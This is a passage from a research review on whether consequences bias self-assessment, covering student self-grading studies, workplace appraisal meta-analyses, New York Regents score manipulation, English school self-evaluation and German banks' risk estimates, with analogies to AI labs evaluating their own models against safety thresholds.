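The Cádiz researchers also could not separate the effect of the stakes from that of the course. They did not assign students to the two classes at random, and students may find it harder to judge their own work in one subject than in the other. Students graded themselves before sitting an exam worth 60 per cent of the mark. If one course's exam contained more surprises, students in that course would have predicted their marks less accurately, however honest they were. There was also only one marker, and Tejeiro and colleagues acknowledge that professors' marks vary in reliability too.

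Andrade (2019), in *A Critical Review of Research on Student Self-Assessment*, draws firmer conclusions from this study than it supports. She writes that overestimation increased dramatically when the self-grades counted, that students "are not stupid" and will be motivated to inflate a grade they can influence, and that no further research is needed to demonstrate it. The motive is plausible, but the Cádiz students inflated their grades very little on average, and some of the largest errors were underestimates. The students also had only 0.15 points at stake, so the experiment is little guide to what people do when much more depends on the answer, as when a lab decides whether to declare a model dangerous.

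### Grading oneself instead of sitting an exam

A larger study did assign students at random. In *Promoting deep approach to learning and self-efficacy*, Nieminen, Asikainen and Rämö studied a seven-week linear algebra course at the University of Helsinki. Half of the students would sit an exam at the end, and the other half would choose their own final grade, from 0 (a fail) to 5. Of the 426 students who began the course, 313 finished, and the researchers analysed 299 of these: 147 who took the exam and 152 who graded themselves.

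Both groups practised self-assessment during the course. They had a grid that described what a student should be able to do for each grade in nine topics, such as solving linear systems or writing mathematics. Twice, they compared their skills with the grid, and software told them how well their answers matched the exercises they had completed. At the end, the self-graders went through the topics once more and chose a final grade, without being given a formula for combining the topics.

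The software then computed a grade from each student's coursework and flagged any self-grade that differed from it by more than one grade. All the students had known since the start of the course that this check existed and that its only purpose was to catch obvious cheating. The check flagged 32 students, whose cases went to the teacher in charge. Fourteen had graded themselves very high for the work they had done. The other 18 could keep their grade, or raise it if it was much too low. So even with a check in place, roughly one self-grader in eleven claimed a grade far higher than the coursework seemed to justify.

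After the course, all the students answered a survey about how they had studied. Education researchers distinguish a deep approach to learning, which means trying to understand the material, from a surface approach, which means memorising fragments of it. Self-graders reported more of the deep approach, by nearly 0.4 standard deviations, and less of the surface approach, by about 0.3. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but its test results fit this order.) Self-graders also scored 0.59 standard deviations higher on self-efficacy, the belief that one can succeed at a particular kind of task.

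Nieminen and colleagues suggest that students who control their own grade study for themselves and not for the teacher. This would be an important exception to the general finding that assessments support learning less when they count toward grades. However, the students who didn't set their own grades had an exam to prepare for, and this alone may have led them to memorise more. The survey also took place just after one group had sat the exam and the other had awarded themselves grades, which could explain some of the difference in confidence.

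There is also no evidence that the self-graders learned more. The two groups did about equally well on coursework, and they took no common final test. Among the 52 students who combined deep and surface approaches, self-graders scored 66 per cent on coursework, against 74 per cent for the other group. Nieminen and colleagues think that students who normally rely on memorising may have found it hard to adapt to grading themselves. Some of them may also have worked less without an exam ahead.

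The researchers did not compare how accurately the two groups graded themselves, which is the most serious gap for the question of honesty. They could have, because students who were going to take the exam had also graded themselves topic by topic during the course, when nothing depended on it. Without that comparison, nobody knows how many of the 14 students would have overrated themselves anyway.

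The stakes were also lower than at most universities. Finnish students can usually retake exams several times, and employers rarely ask for their grades. A student might have been more tempted to inflate their self-grade at a university where one mark could decide a career.

### How well the software could check

In *Evaluating students' self-assessment in large classes*, Häsä, Rämö and Virtanen looked more closely at how accurate such self-grades are. They studied 158 students who graded themselves in a first-year linear algebra course that used the same method. For two topics, they compared each student's self-grade with the grade the software computed.

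| Self-grade compared with the computed grade | Matrices | Reading and writing mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| More than one grade higher | 27 students | 23 students |
| One grade higher | 26 | 20 |
| The same | 86 | 75 |
| One grade lower | 19 | 34 |
| More than one grade lower | 0 | 6 |

More than 80 per cent of the self-grades were within one grade of the software's. On average, students rated themselves 0.45 of a grade above the software in matrices and 0.19 above it in reading and writing, which is noticeable on a scale of 0 to 5. In matrices, most of the disagreements were in the students' favour.

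There was less inflation in reading and writing mathematics, even though it is a vaguer skill and a generous grade is harder to disprove. Häsä and colleagues suggest that students could easily recognise whether they had mastered matrices, but hesitated to give themselves the top grade for a general skill without clear evidence. Uncertainty seems to have made these students, who had to write down reasons for their grades, more cautious. This is a mild counterexample to the worry that subjective standards, such as those Anthropic applied to its research threshold, always make assessors lenient, although the students had no deadline to meet or product to release.

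The close agreement may be partly circular, because students received the software's comments on their self-assessments throughout the course and could learn what it was likely to accept. Häsä and colleagues do not establish how much this feedback affected the final self-grades.

They also tested the software by having the course teacher examine all the work of two students whose self-grades differed from the software's. The teacher did not know the students' self-grades. One conscientious student had self-graded a 4 in both topics. The software had computed a 5 for each, and the teacher agreed with the 5s.

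The other student claimed a 5 in matrices, where the software computed a 3 and the teacher settled on a 4. In reading and writing, the student claimed a 3 and the software computed a 1, but the teacher agreed with the student. The student had handed in only a fraction of the exercises, and the software could not distinguish a missing exercise from a missing skill. The teacher could see some of those skills in the intermediate steps of exercises on other topics.

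These two cases show why a mismatch with an automatic check doesn't prove that a student inflated their grade, though two cases are too few to tell how often the software is wrong. Some of the 27 students who graded themselves more than one grade above the software in matrices may have been right, or at least closer to the truth than the table suggests. A check of this kind can reliably pick out cases for a person to examine, which is how the Helsinki teachers used it, even when it isn't accurate enough to decide them.

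### Many studies of accuracy, few of stakes

Researchers have compared students' self-grades with their teachers' grades since at least 1932. Several teams have pooled the results in meta-analyses much larger than the experiments in Cádiz and Helsinki, but most of these meta-analyses were not designed to isolate the effect of stakes.

Falchikov and Boud (1989), in *Student self-assessment in higher education*, looked for factors that bring self-marks closer to teachers' marks. Agreement was closer in better-designed studies and also depended on the level of the course. The factors listed in their abstract do not include whether the self-mark counted toward the grade. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment* combined 67 studies with more than 68,500 participants and found an average correlation of 0.47 between learners' self-assessments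 and their performance. The correlation varied with training and the kind of criteria learners used, but the abstract does not mention stakes either.

Accuracy varies greatly between fields. Among the reviews that Nieminen and Boud examined, one reported an average correlation of 0.21 between students' and experts' ratings in medical education, and another reported 0.63 in second-language education. Some medical educators concluded that people cannot judge their own abilities and that self-assessment should be dropped. A language learner ordering a meal finds out at once whether the waiter understood, while a medical student may wait much longer to learn that a diagnosis was wrong. Such differences between fields have nothing to do with honesty, and they are larger than the difference between the two classes in Cádiz.

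The most relevant meta-analysis, *How Accurate Are Our Students?* (León, Panadero and García-Martínez, 2023), pooled 160 articles covering 29,352 participants. On average, students rated their work about 0.21 standard deviations higher than experts did, and the correlation between the two ratings was about 0.44. The Cádiz students over-graded themselves by roughly 0.3 standard deviations with stakes and 0.1 without, both fairly close to the average. However, the correlation in the class with stakes was 0.10, much lower than the average.

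León and colleagues tested nine possible influences on accuracy, including whether students had an incentive and whether the assessment had a formative purpose. Students overestimated themselves less when they received feedback, had more experience of self-assessment or knew the subject better. Incentives do not appear in their list of factors that reduced overestimation. Students also overestimated themselves less when the assessment was *not* formative, which is the opposite of what we would expect if stakes were the main cause of inflation.

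One possible explanation is that students try harder to be accurate when accuracy seems to matter. León and colleagues, quoted in Mario Education's *Self-Assessment*, propose telling students that accurate scores are important even when the purpose is formative, and say they found no study that had done so. A student who scores a draft only to get ideas for improving it has little reason to spend time getting the score right, since a score one point too high does little harm. The Cádiz researchers reasoned similarly when they predicted that stakes would improve accuracy.

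The finding does not show that stakes make people honest, because it comes from comparing studies whose students and tasks differed in many other ways. León and colleagues also warn that results varied widely and that many articles left out crucial details of their methods. And the self-grade did not necessarily count in studies labelled "not formative". Andrade, for example, classifies as summative a study in which children told a story and then pointed to a happy or sad face to show how well they had done, although they gained nothing by choosing the happiest face.

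### Whether the two purposes can be separated

Many education researchers advise teachers to use self-assessment for learning rather than grading. Andrade argues that its purpose is to give students feedback they can use, so it is almost pointless if they can't correct their work afterwards. She reports that when students assess themselves for learning, their judgments are relatively consistent with those of outside assessors. Nieminen and colleagues object that writers often advise against using self-assessment for grades without citing data, and that some simply assume human nature will make students dishonest.

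Maddalena Taras, a specialist in assessment, objects more fundamentally that formative and summative assessment cannot be completely separated, because people have to judge their work before they can improve it. Taras (2008), in *Summative and formative assessment*, argues that either kind is difficult to understand without understanding how the two are related, and that researchers have distorted the relationship by neglecting it. A later paper by Taras applies the same relationship to self-assessment. A student who decides that a proof needs another step has already compared it with some idea of a finished proof, and a grade would record much the same comparison.

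This is a good argument against treating formative assessment as a gentler activity that involves no verdict, but it is less persuasive as a case for making self-grades count. Students are tempted to inflate their grades because of what happens after the judgment, and teachers can change that. They can let a student conclude that a proof deserves a 3 without recording the 3.

Taras also had a political reason for wanting students to take part in grading. According to Tejeiro and colleagues' summary of a 2001 article, students whose judgments never affect the grade still have little power in a university. Tan, another writer on assessment, replied that students gain power only if their own mark takes priority over the professor's. Race had similarly argued in 1991 that little power is redistributed if the professor accepts a self-grade only when it looks satisfactory. In the Helsinki course,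 for example, the teachers wanted students to decide their own grades but also needed the software to catch those who abused the privilege, and every such check returns some power to the teachers.

A stronger practical argument for letting self-grades count is that graduates often have to judge their own work when something important depends on it, with no teacher to correct them. Nieminen and colleagues see grading oneself as preparation for this. On that view, a course that removes all consequences from self-assessment trains students for the easier task of judging their work when nothing depends on the result. Neither study followed its students long enough to show whether such practice helps later.

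Students may believe a self-assessment has consequences even when their teacher attaches none. Tejeiro and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Lew and Schmidt, in which many students thought they could use their self-assessments to influence how their professor graded them. Other researchers they cite found that students often assessed themselves according to what they thought their professor expected.

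Students can also perceive higher stakes than the official ones. Some Cádiz students became stressed over a self-grade worth at most half a point. Taras had observed that having to assess themselves worries weaker students more than stronger ones, so the same rule can feel more threatening to some students than to others.

Students in the Cádiz class without stakes were told that their self-grades would help improve future editions of the course. But they handed them to the professor who was about to mark their exams, and some may have suspected that a confident self-grade would raise their mark or that an arrogant one would lower it. If so, the study compared students whose self-grades officially counted with a class in which some suspected theirs did too, and it could have underestimated how much more accurate students would be if they felt entirely safe. The researchers interviewed nobody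 from the class without stakes, so they could not tell how many students had believed what they were told.

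## Workplace ratings used for pay and for development

The Cádiz students could gain only a fraction of a point by overrating themselves. At work, a performance rating can help decide someone's pay rise, promotion or dismissal. Psychologists have studied since the 1950s whether these uses change the ratings. Most of their studies concern people who rate others, but these studies are still relevant to AI labs because a lab's testers often judge a model that their colleagues built, and must go on working with those colleagues afterwards.

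### How much higher ratings are when pay depends on them

In 1951, Taylor and Wherry predicted that managers would give higher ratings for administrative purposes, such as pay and promotion, than for research or for developing employees' skills. Over the next four decades, roughly half the studies supported the prediction. *Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) pooled 22 studies with a total sample of 57,775. In each study, researchers had varied the stated purpose of the ratings, so a difference in ratings is unlikely to mean that one group of workers had performed better.

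Ratings for administrative purposes averaged 0.25 standard deviations higher. Jawahar and Williams corrected this figure for random disagreement between raters, which makes a difference in standard deviations look smaller. They assumed that two supervisors' ratings of the same worker would correlate at 0.60, and divided 0.25 by the square root of 0.60 to get 0.32. *An updated meta-analysis of the interrater reliability of supervisory performance ratings* (Zhou, Sackett and colleagues, 2024) estimates the correlation at 0.65, which would lower the result only slightly, to 0.31.

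If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.32 means that an average worker's rating when pay is at stake would be higher than about 63 per cent of the ratings that managers give for research.

Three large studies supplied 92 per cent of the total sample, and one of them, on naval appraisals, supplied well over half. Jawahar and Williams therefore gave every study equal weight. Leaving out the naval study then changed the uncorrected average only from 0.25 to 0.24. But the effect varied greatly between studies, and chance explained only about 2 per cent of the variation. They estimated that the true effect would lie between −0.46 and 1.11 in 95 per cent of settings. On those figures, administrative ratings would be no higher than developmental ratings in about one setting in five.

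It is less clear whether pay also makes ratings less accurate. Jawahar and Williams cite earlier work in which job interview scores correlated at 0.47 with later performance ratings made for research and at 0.36 with administrative ones, as one would expect if pay had distorted the administrative ratings. For two intelligence tests, the correlation was higher with administrative ratings (0.83) than with research ratings (0.57), although the 0.83 came from only 581 people. The workplace evidence that pay inflates ratings is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes them less accurate, the reverse of the pattern in Cádiz.

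### Why the effect was larger among real managers

The size of the effect depended on who rated whom, and where. The table gives the corrected differences and the percentile at which an average worker would appear.

| Studies | Number of studies | Difference in standard deviations | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| In real organisations or classrooms | 16 | 0.41 | 66th |
| In laboratories | 6 | 0.09 | 54th |
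| Raters from organisations | 8 | 0.50 | 69th |
| Student raters | 14 | 0.22 | 59th |
| Rating someone below them | 11 | 0.40 | 66th |
| Rating someone above them | 8 | 0.09 | 54th |

Laboratory volunteers rate an imaginary worker they have read about or someone in a video and then leave, whereas a manager who gives a low rating may cost a real person a pay rise and then has to face that person every day. Jawahar and Williams add that practising managers understand office politics better than students do. Some managers inflate ratings to reward people they like or encourage loyalty, and some deflate them to punish a rebellious subordinate who works well.

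These comparisons overlap, so they cannot show which difference matters most. Jawahar and Williams also report a larger effect when raters had observed real people than when they had read descriptions or watched videos, but the 16 studies with real people seem to be the same 16 done outside laboratories. The evidence for each comparison is also weaker than it looks. Counting gaps in either direction, chance alone would produce one as large as the gap between laboratory and field studies about one time in twenty, and one as large as either of the other two about one time in fifteen.

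Still, the pattern makes sense, and it is a reason not to test AI labs by simulation. Volunteers pretending to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release would have no colleagues waiting for the answer, so they would probably show less bias than a real safety team.

The type of rating form may matter too. Most studies used graphic scales, on which a rater marks a point between poor and excellent, and the effect in those studies was 0.34. Psychologists introduced forced-choice forms to prevent inflated ratings. The rater must choose which of several statements fits a worker best, without being able to tell easily which choice will raise the score. The effect on these forms was 0.18. It was only 0.03 on behaviourally anchored scales, which describe the conduct that each point stands for.

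The differences between formats were not statistically significant. Only three studies used forced choice, and only two, with 360 participants in total, used behavioural anchors. The few studies that compared graphic scales with another format are somewhat more persuasive, and they also found graphic scales more open to inflation. A capability threshold that names a concrete task resembles a behavioural anchor, so these results give a little support for writing thresholds that way.

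Jawahar and Williams had also expected more inflation when a rating served several purposes, such as tenure, salary and promotion. The effect was 0.36 in studies where the rating had several purposes and 0.31 where it had only one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also found almost no difference between rating people and deciding directly on their pay or promotion. So there is good evidence that ratings rise when something depends on them, but little evidence that they rise further when more depends on them. None of the studies involved stakes as high as a penalty that could threaten a whole company.

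### Pay and coaching at General Electric

If managers distort ratings that affect pay, a company could try to discuss improvement separately from pay. The best-known argument for doing so is "Split Roles in Performance Appraisal" (1965), by Herbert Meyer, Emanuel Kay and John French, which drew on their study of appraisals at General Electric.

Smith and Rutigliano's *Scrap Your Performance Appraisal System* describes a study in which researchers chose a site where appraisals should have worked well. Managers there rated people on their job responsibilities instead of their personalities, and had been trained intensively to conduct the reviews. They typically made slightly more positive comments than negative ones, but the praise tended to be general and the criticism specific. Employees largely ignored the praise, which they took as a way to soften the criticism that would follow. Criticism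 made them defensive, and the more of it they received, the more their performance declined afterwards.

The reviews took place around the time of the annual pay decision, and employees suspected that managers brought up faults to justify a small raise rather than to help them improve. Meyer, Kay and French recommended discussing pay and improvement on separate occasions. They also found better results where managers replaced the annual appraisal with sessions that used specific short-term goals to plan work and review progress.

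*Whither Performance Appraisal*, a later article in a training journal, explains the reasoning behind split roles. Employees find feedback meaningful when their manager acts as a counsellor, but most appraisal systems also make the manager a judge, and the article describes these roles as incompatible. When an employee admits to a weakness, the manager can help them improve but also has a reason to refuse them a raise.

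The General Electric findings do not show that the link to pay caused the harm. Managers may have most heavily criticised people whose work was already getting worse and would have declined anyway. The work-planning sessions also differed from annual appraisals in several ways at once, including how often they took place and how specific the goals were.

General Electric later commissioned a much larger study of its own appraisals. *An Appraisal of Performance Appraisal* (Resnick and Mohrman, 1981) reports on more than 2,000 questionnaires from managers and their subordinates at nine sites. Written procedures required managers to discuss pay and performance separately, and 30 per cent of managers thought an appraisal should not be used to communicate pay decisions at all. Among subordinates, however, 68 per cent thought appraisals should serve this purpose to a great extent, and 87 per cent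 wanted at least some discussion of pay.

Two members of the research team, Prince and Lawler (1982), examined whether discussing pay did any harm. *The Impact of Discussing Salary Action in the Performance Appraisal Meeting* compared meetings with and without such a discussion. Their tentative conclusions, as summarised by Resnick and Mohrman, mostly favoured discussing pay. A manager who has to explain a pay rise must give more detailed reasons, which gives the subordinate something definite to respond to. Employees also learn from the amount what the company really values. However, managers may have been more willing to bring up pay when they had good news, so the discussion may not account for all of the benefit.

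Resnick and Mohrman nevertheless recommended separate meetings, provided that managers made the connection clear. The appraisal would mention pay briefly, and a later meeting would explain how the appraisal had affected it. They thought that avoiding any mention of pay could itself contaminate the discussion of performance. A few interviews at the company suggested that many employees underestimated how much appraisals affected their pay and promotion. Separate meetings had hidden the full effect from these employees.

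When an organization promises that a report is only for learning, it matters whether the stakes have been removed or only hidden. Jawahar and Williams considered whether a company could collect ratings "for research purposes" and then use them to set pay. They called this dishonest at worst and a one-time solution at best, since managers would know better the next time. If a regulator asked labs for candid reports and then used them as evidence, the labs would probably be less candid the next time.

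### When someone else does the judging

A company can go further than holding separate meetings and give the two roles to different people. Boswell and Boudreau (1998), in *Separating the Multiple Uses of Performance Appraisal*, studied an organisation that moved evaluation and discipline from employees' immediate supervisor to that supervisor's boss. The immediate supervisor was to act as a coach or mentor, with little or no part in the evaluation. The study compared these employees with a control group whose appraisals had not changed.

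If the General Electric argument is right, the new arrangement should have made employees more comfortable with appraisal and more eager to improve. But their attitudes did not change, and they said they were less likely than the control group to use development tools in the future.

One plausible explanation is that employees use such tools partly to impress the person who decides their pay. Once the supervisor no longer made that decision, employees had less to gain from being seen by the supervisor signing up for extra training. A coach without authority may also be less able to reward new skills with a promotion or more interesting work. Or employees may not have believed in the separation, since a coach could still talk to the person who decided their pay.

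The result gives some reason to doubt that separation works by itself, but it does not settle whether separation makes people more honest. Boswell and Boudreau measured attitudes and intentions, but the case for a separate coach depends on what employees are willing to admit. Employees might have talked more openly about their mistakes and still felt less need for training courses. The two groups may also have differed in ways unrelated to the new system.

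Stephan and Dorfman (1989), in *Administrative and Developmental Functions in Performance Appraisals*, found that people worked more accurately but no faster after administrative feedback, and faster but no more accurately after developmental feedback. A company that removed every consequence might therefore lose some of the care people take when they know somebody is judging them.

An AI lab could face a similar difficulty. If its testers had no influence over whether a model was released, engineers would have less reason to hide problems from them, but also less reason to fix what the testers found, especially with a release date approaching.

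### How people rate themselves at work

Employees' ratings of their own work agree poorly with their supervisors' ratings. Heidemeier and Moser (2009), in *Self-other agreement in job performance ratings*, combined 115 samples with 37,752 people and found an average correlation of 0.22, or 0.34 after correcting for random error. The uncorrected correlation is about half the 0.44 for students and experts, and well below the 0.65 that Zhou and colleagues found between two supervisors. In Western samples, employees rated themselves 0.32 standard deviations higher than their supervisors did. This gap depended on the context and on the format and content of the scale.

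The overall gap happens to match the effect of pay on ratings of others, but it does not measure the effect of stakes, because employees and supervisors also see different parts of the job. Fisher and Russ (1986), in *Self and Superior Assessment*, describe a study in which 65 per cent of lower-level supervisors called their own performance outstanding or highly satisfactory, while their bosses rated only 23 per cent of them that highly. Either group could have been too generous or too harsh.

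Managers sometimes rate their subordinates more favourably than the subordinates rate themselves. In the later General Electric survey, 46 per cent of managers said that their subordinate's performance had improved since the appraisal, but only 7 per cent of subordinates said their own had. The managers had conducted those appraisals, so by reporting an improvement they were also giving themselves credit.

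The closest workplace test of whether stakes inflate self-ratings is a field experiment by Farh and Werbel (1985), *Effects of the Purpose of the Appraisal and Expectation of Validation*. They found that leniency in self-ratings varied with the purpose of the rating and with whether people believed that someone might check their answers against independent measures of performance. In their meta-analysis, Jawahar and Williams list a 1986 version of the paper among the studies in which ratings were more lenient for administrative purposes.

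The second factor may be the more useful one for AI labs, because an outside body can threaten to check a report even when it cannot lower the stakes. Fisher and Russ cite a review by Mabe and West, which also found that people judged their abilities more accurately when they knew that someone might compare their answers with objective measures. People were also more accurate when they had experience of self-evaluation and compared themselves with others instead of with an absolute standard. *Assessing Self-Appraisal of Job Performance as an Evaluation Device* reports no sign of leniency in self-ratings made at work under the conditions that Mabe and West had identified as favourable.

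Checking works only on what people report, and some people prefer not to find out how well they are doing. Fisher and Russ also describe a 1982 study in which Meyer and Starke let students on a counselling course score one of two tests they had already taken and compare the result with other people's. One was an intelligence test and the other was a questionnaire about preferences, with no right answers. Among students who rated their own ability in the top quarter, 72 per cent chose the intelligence test, while 67 per cent of those who rated it low chose the questionnaire. Self-rated ability had no relationship to measured intelligence, so many of the students who avoided the intelligence test would have done well on it.

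Other experiments have found that people prefer informative tests even when led to think their ability is low, so this avoidance is not universal. A lab that suspects its model is dangerous can similarly choose how informative its tests are when its safety framework does not specify which ones it must run.

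## Schools and banks that score themselves against a threshold

Students and employees judge themselves as individuals, but an AI lab's staff compare test results with a threshold knowing what their organisation will have to do if a model crosses it. New York's high schools have made similar judgments about more than a million exams, and Germany's largest banks about hundreds of thousands of loans. Economists therefore had enough data to estimate how far the judgments were off, and in which direction.

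### New York's teachers and the pass mark

High-school students in New York State take Regents Examinations in five core subjects, each scored from 0 to 100. In the 2000s, students needed at least 65 in every subject for the standard diploma, while 55 was enough for a lesser diploma that the state was phasing out. Teachers at the student's own school marked the exams, which is unusual for such important exams. In mathematics and science, they had to mark an exam a second time if it scored between 60 and 64.

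Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, looked for signs that teachers had raised scores to get students over a cutoff. They took about 1.6 million core exams that New York City students sat between 2004 and 2010 and counted how many received each score. They then fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out scores around the cutoffs of 55 and 65, to predict how many exams would have received those scores without manipulation.

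Suppose, with invented numbers, that the curve predicts 1,000 exams between 60 and 64. If there are only 560, and 440 more than predicted at 65, then teachers have probably lifted 44 per cent of the near misses. In the real data, Dee and colleagues estimated that teachers had lifted 43.9 per cent of the scores that would have fallen just short of a pass mark, or about 6 per cent of all core exams. Andrews (2016), writing for Stanford's education school, reported that students were 14 times as likely to score 65 as 64 on the history exam.

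Teachers who were only correcting mistakes in a second marking could have changed many scores near the pass mark, but they would have lowered some as well as raised others, and the raised scores would not have clustered so closely at the pass mark itself. In mathematics and science, nearly all the surplus exams had scores of exactly 55 or 65. The state's tests for younger pupils also had important cutoffs, but the state marked them centrally, and their scores did not cluster at the cutoffs.

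Teachers raised scores more often in English and history, where essays left more to their judgment. A 2001 chemistry exam with only multiple-choice questions still showed a smaller jump at the pass marks, so the stricter format made manipulation harder but did not prevent it.

### What stopped the manipulation

In February 2011, the *Wall Street Journal* published an exposé based on similar statistics. A state official then acknowledged that the department had known about the odd pattern for some time. In May, the state forbade schools to re-mark any exam. It later barred teachers from marking their own students' exams, starting in 2013. New York City tried central marking in about half its high schools in June 2012. The table shows the share of near misses that teachers raised to 65.

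| June exams | Rules | Schools in the 2012 trial | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Schools mark their own exams and re-mark near misses | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011 | Schools mark their own exams once | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012 | Teachers from other schools mark exams for the trial schools only | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013 | Teachers from other schools mark all exams | None detected | None detected |

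The 2010 percentages are higher than the earlier average because they cover only the 65 mark, which by then was the one that mattered to nearly all students.

The ban on re-marking came three months after the exposé, so some of the 2011 drop may reflect teachers' fear of further publicity. The 2012 figures are better evidence about outside marking because both groups of schools had faced the same scandal and ban. The city did not assign schools to the trial at random, but the two groups had performed similarly on earlier exams. Dee and colleagues could not tell whether outside marking would have been enough without the ban.

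### Why teachers did it

Dee and colleagues ran several tests of whether the explanation was that teachers or their schools gained from higher pass rates, and found no support for it.

Teachers lifted 60 per cent of near misses in 2001 and 2002, before schools faced penalties and public grades that depended partly on Regents results, and 42 per cent in 2008 to 2010, when they did. Schools with a D or F from the city, which had the most to fear, lifted scores about as often as schools with an A or B. In a randomised experiment, some schools could earn up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting targets that included Regents pass rates. Their teachers lifted 41 per cent of near misses, against 44 per cent in schools not offered the bonus.

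Dee and colleagues conclude that teachers probably wanted to spare students the consequences of barely failing, and that doing so had become a custom. The custom seems to have belonged to particular groups of teachers. A department's rate of manipulation tended to persist when the same teachers stayed, but once all of them had left, the old rate barely predicted the new one.

This matters for AI labs because conflict-of-interest rules usually cover financial interests. A safety tester with no shares in the company might still want to spare colleagues a cancelled release, especially if the model has only just exceeded the threshold. The bonus experiment doesn't show that money is harmless. Teachers were already raising nearly half of the scores that fell just short, and the bonus was modest and depended on the whole school's results, so each teacher had little reason to raise more.

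### Students who gained and students who lost

When the manipulation ended, some students failed who would previously have passed. Dee and colleagues compared them with students who scored safely above the passing line, before and after the reforms, to estimate the effect of raising a score.

| Share of these students | What happened without the lifted score | Effect of lifting the score |
|---|---|---|
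| About 50% | They retook the exam, passed and graduated | Saved them a retake |
| About 23% | They did not graduate, and would not have done so anyway | None on graduation |
| About 17% | They did not graduate | Would have let them graduate |
| About 10% | They retook the exam, passed and went on to advanced courses | Would have kept them from going further |

The estimate for the last group is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard. If it is right, teachers' kindness led some students to miss the extra study that would have prepared them for harder courses. A false pass takes away a reason to improve, which is also the danger when a lab wrongly reports that a model needs no further safeguards.

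But manipulation also let about 1,000 more students graduate each year in New York City. The teachers may have been right that the rule was too harsh for some students. Karnofsky took a similar view of Anthropic's upper capability thresholds. People who believe a penalty is disproportionate may bias their judgment without feeling dishonest, and stricter penalties could make this more common.

### Self-evaluation for school inspectors in England

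In 2005, England's school inspectorate, Ofsted, introduced a standard form on which schools evaluated themselves before an inspection. Ofsted and the education department wrote in *Improving performance through school self-evaluation and improvement planning* (2006) that the needs of the school should govern self-evaluation, rather than the requirements of outside bodies. In the same guidance, they placed self-evaluation at the centre of inspection and warned schools not to confuse the form with the process.

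Many seem to have done so. MacBeath, in *School Self-evaluation Background, Principles and Key Learning*, found that local authorities and schools across the country had adopted Ofsted's framework, and that authorities had typically given up their own schemes. *Self-evaluation is not working*, a report in the education magazine Tes, reported that Cambridge University researchers had concluded that schools were now inspecting themselves instead of evaluating themselves, and that they blamed Ofsted for imposing its own model.

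There is little solid evidence on whether schools wrote the form to improve or to impress. In *School self-evaluation*, Plowright and Godfrey examined how secondary heads used it to evaluate their own leadership. They found strengths and limitations but did not measure whether the heads overrated themselves. Comparing the schools' grades with the inspectors' would not settle the question, because inspectors consulted the form during their visits. In *Self-evaluation forms (SEF)*, Selwyn Ward, who answered readers' questions about inspection, suspected that some leadership teams rated themselves too cautiously, as some of the Cádiz students had.

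The education secretary, Michael Gove, scrapped the form for a different reason. It often ran to 50 pages or more, and he considered it too time-consuming, Tes reported in *Heads trial trimmed down SEF* (2011). The government still wanted schools to evaluate themselves rigorously, but against their own priorities, according to the white paper quoted in *Leader* (2011), a magazine for school leaders. Inspectors no longer expect a self-evaluation in any particular format, according to The Key's *Self-evaluation form (SEF)*, a guide for schools updated in April 2026.

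### How a bank's estimate of risk sets its capital

Banks provide much firmer evidence. A bank lends mostly borrowed money, such as deposits, and some of its shareholders' money. The shareholders' money is the bank's capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Regulators require a minimum amount of capital, and a bank that needs less for each loan can make more loans with the capital it has.

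Basel I, an international agreement of 1988, required banks to hold the same proportion of capital against almost all ordinary company loans. This gave banks a reason to prefer the riskiest loans, which paid more interest but needed no extra capital. The next agreement, Basel II, therefore let banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed, if a supervisor approved the models. Germany introduced Basel II in 2007.

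The bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and an official formula converts this into a percentage called a risk weight. The bank multiplies the loan by the risk weight and must hold capital equal to at least 8 per cent of the result. The table applies this calculation to an unsecured loan of €100.

| Estimated probability of default | Risk weight | Capital required |
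|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 65% | €5.20 |
| 0.54% | 76% | €6.10 |
| Not used (standard rule) | 100% | €8.00 |

The risk weight rises steeply with estimated risk for very safe borrowers and more slowly for risky ones, so a bank saves most by taking a fraction of a percentage point off an estimate that is already low.

### German estimates with and without consequences

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2021), Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied the 45 German banks that chose to use their own models. Each bank moved its loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. So for several years, each bank estimated default risk for all these loans, but the estimates determined its capital for only some of them. Behn and colleagues compared both sets of estimates with the defaults that followed between 2008 and 2012.

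| | Estimate set the capital | Estimate did not set the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly loan records | 237,985 | 59,000 |
| Average predicted default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks underestimated defaults where a low estimate saved capital, and slightly overestimated them elsewhere. The 2008–2009 recession cannot explain the difference, since it affected both groups and the gap persisted through the recovery.

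The two groups contained different borrowers, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that had borrowed from two or more of these banks. A company's probability of default is the same whichever bank estimates it. But for the same company in the same year, banks whose estimates affected their capital requirements gave estimates 22 to 29 per cent lower than banks whose estimates did not. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for some banks being generally more optimistic than others.

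Few studies of self-assessment come so close to a fair test. The same banks made judgments with and without stakes, and later defaults provided an independent measure. Supervisors did not choose portfolios at random, but they approved the best-developed models first, and those models were slightly better at predicting which borrowers would default. The banks' estimates thus understated risk even though they ranked borrowers no less accurately.

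The shortfall was largest where it saved banks the most capital. Behn and colleagues took the loans whose estimates counted and divided them into four equal groups by reported risk.

| Reported risk | Actual defaults as a multiple of predicted | Capital per €100, using predictions | Capital per €100, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| Second quarter | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
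| Third quarter | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Highest quarter | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

With accurate estimates, the banks would have needed an extra €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, 76 per cent more than the rules required. About €24 billion of this came from the supposedly safest quarter. Banks with little capital to spare also reported lower risks for the same company than better-capitalised banks.

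### Whether the banks knew

The interest rates suggest that banks knew they were understating the risk. Banks charged more on the loans they had described to supervisors as safer, even when lending to the same company. Behn and colleagues had to infer these rates from other records and could do so for only a small part of the sample, but the higher rates are hard to explain if the banks simply didn't know.

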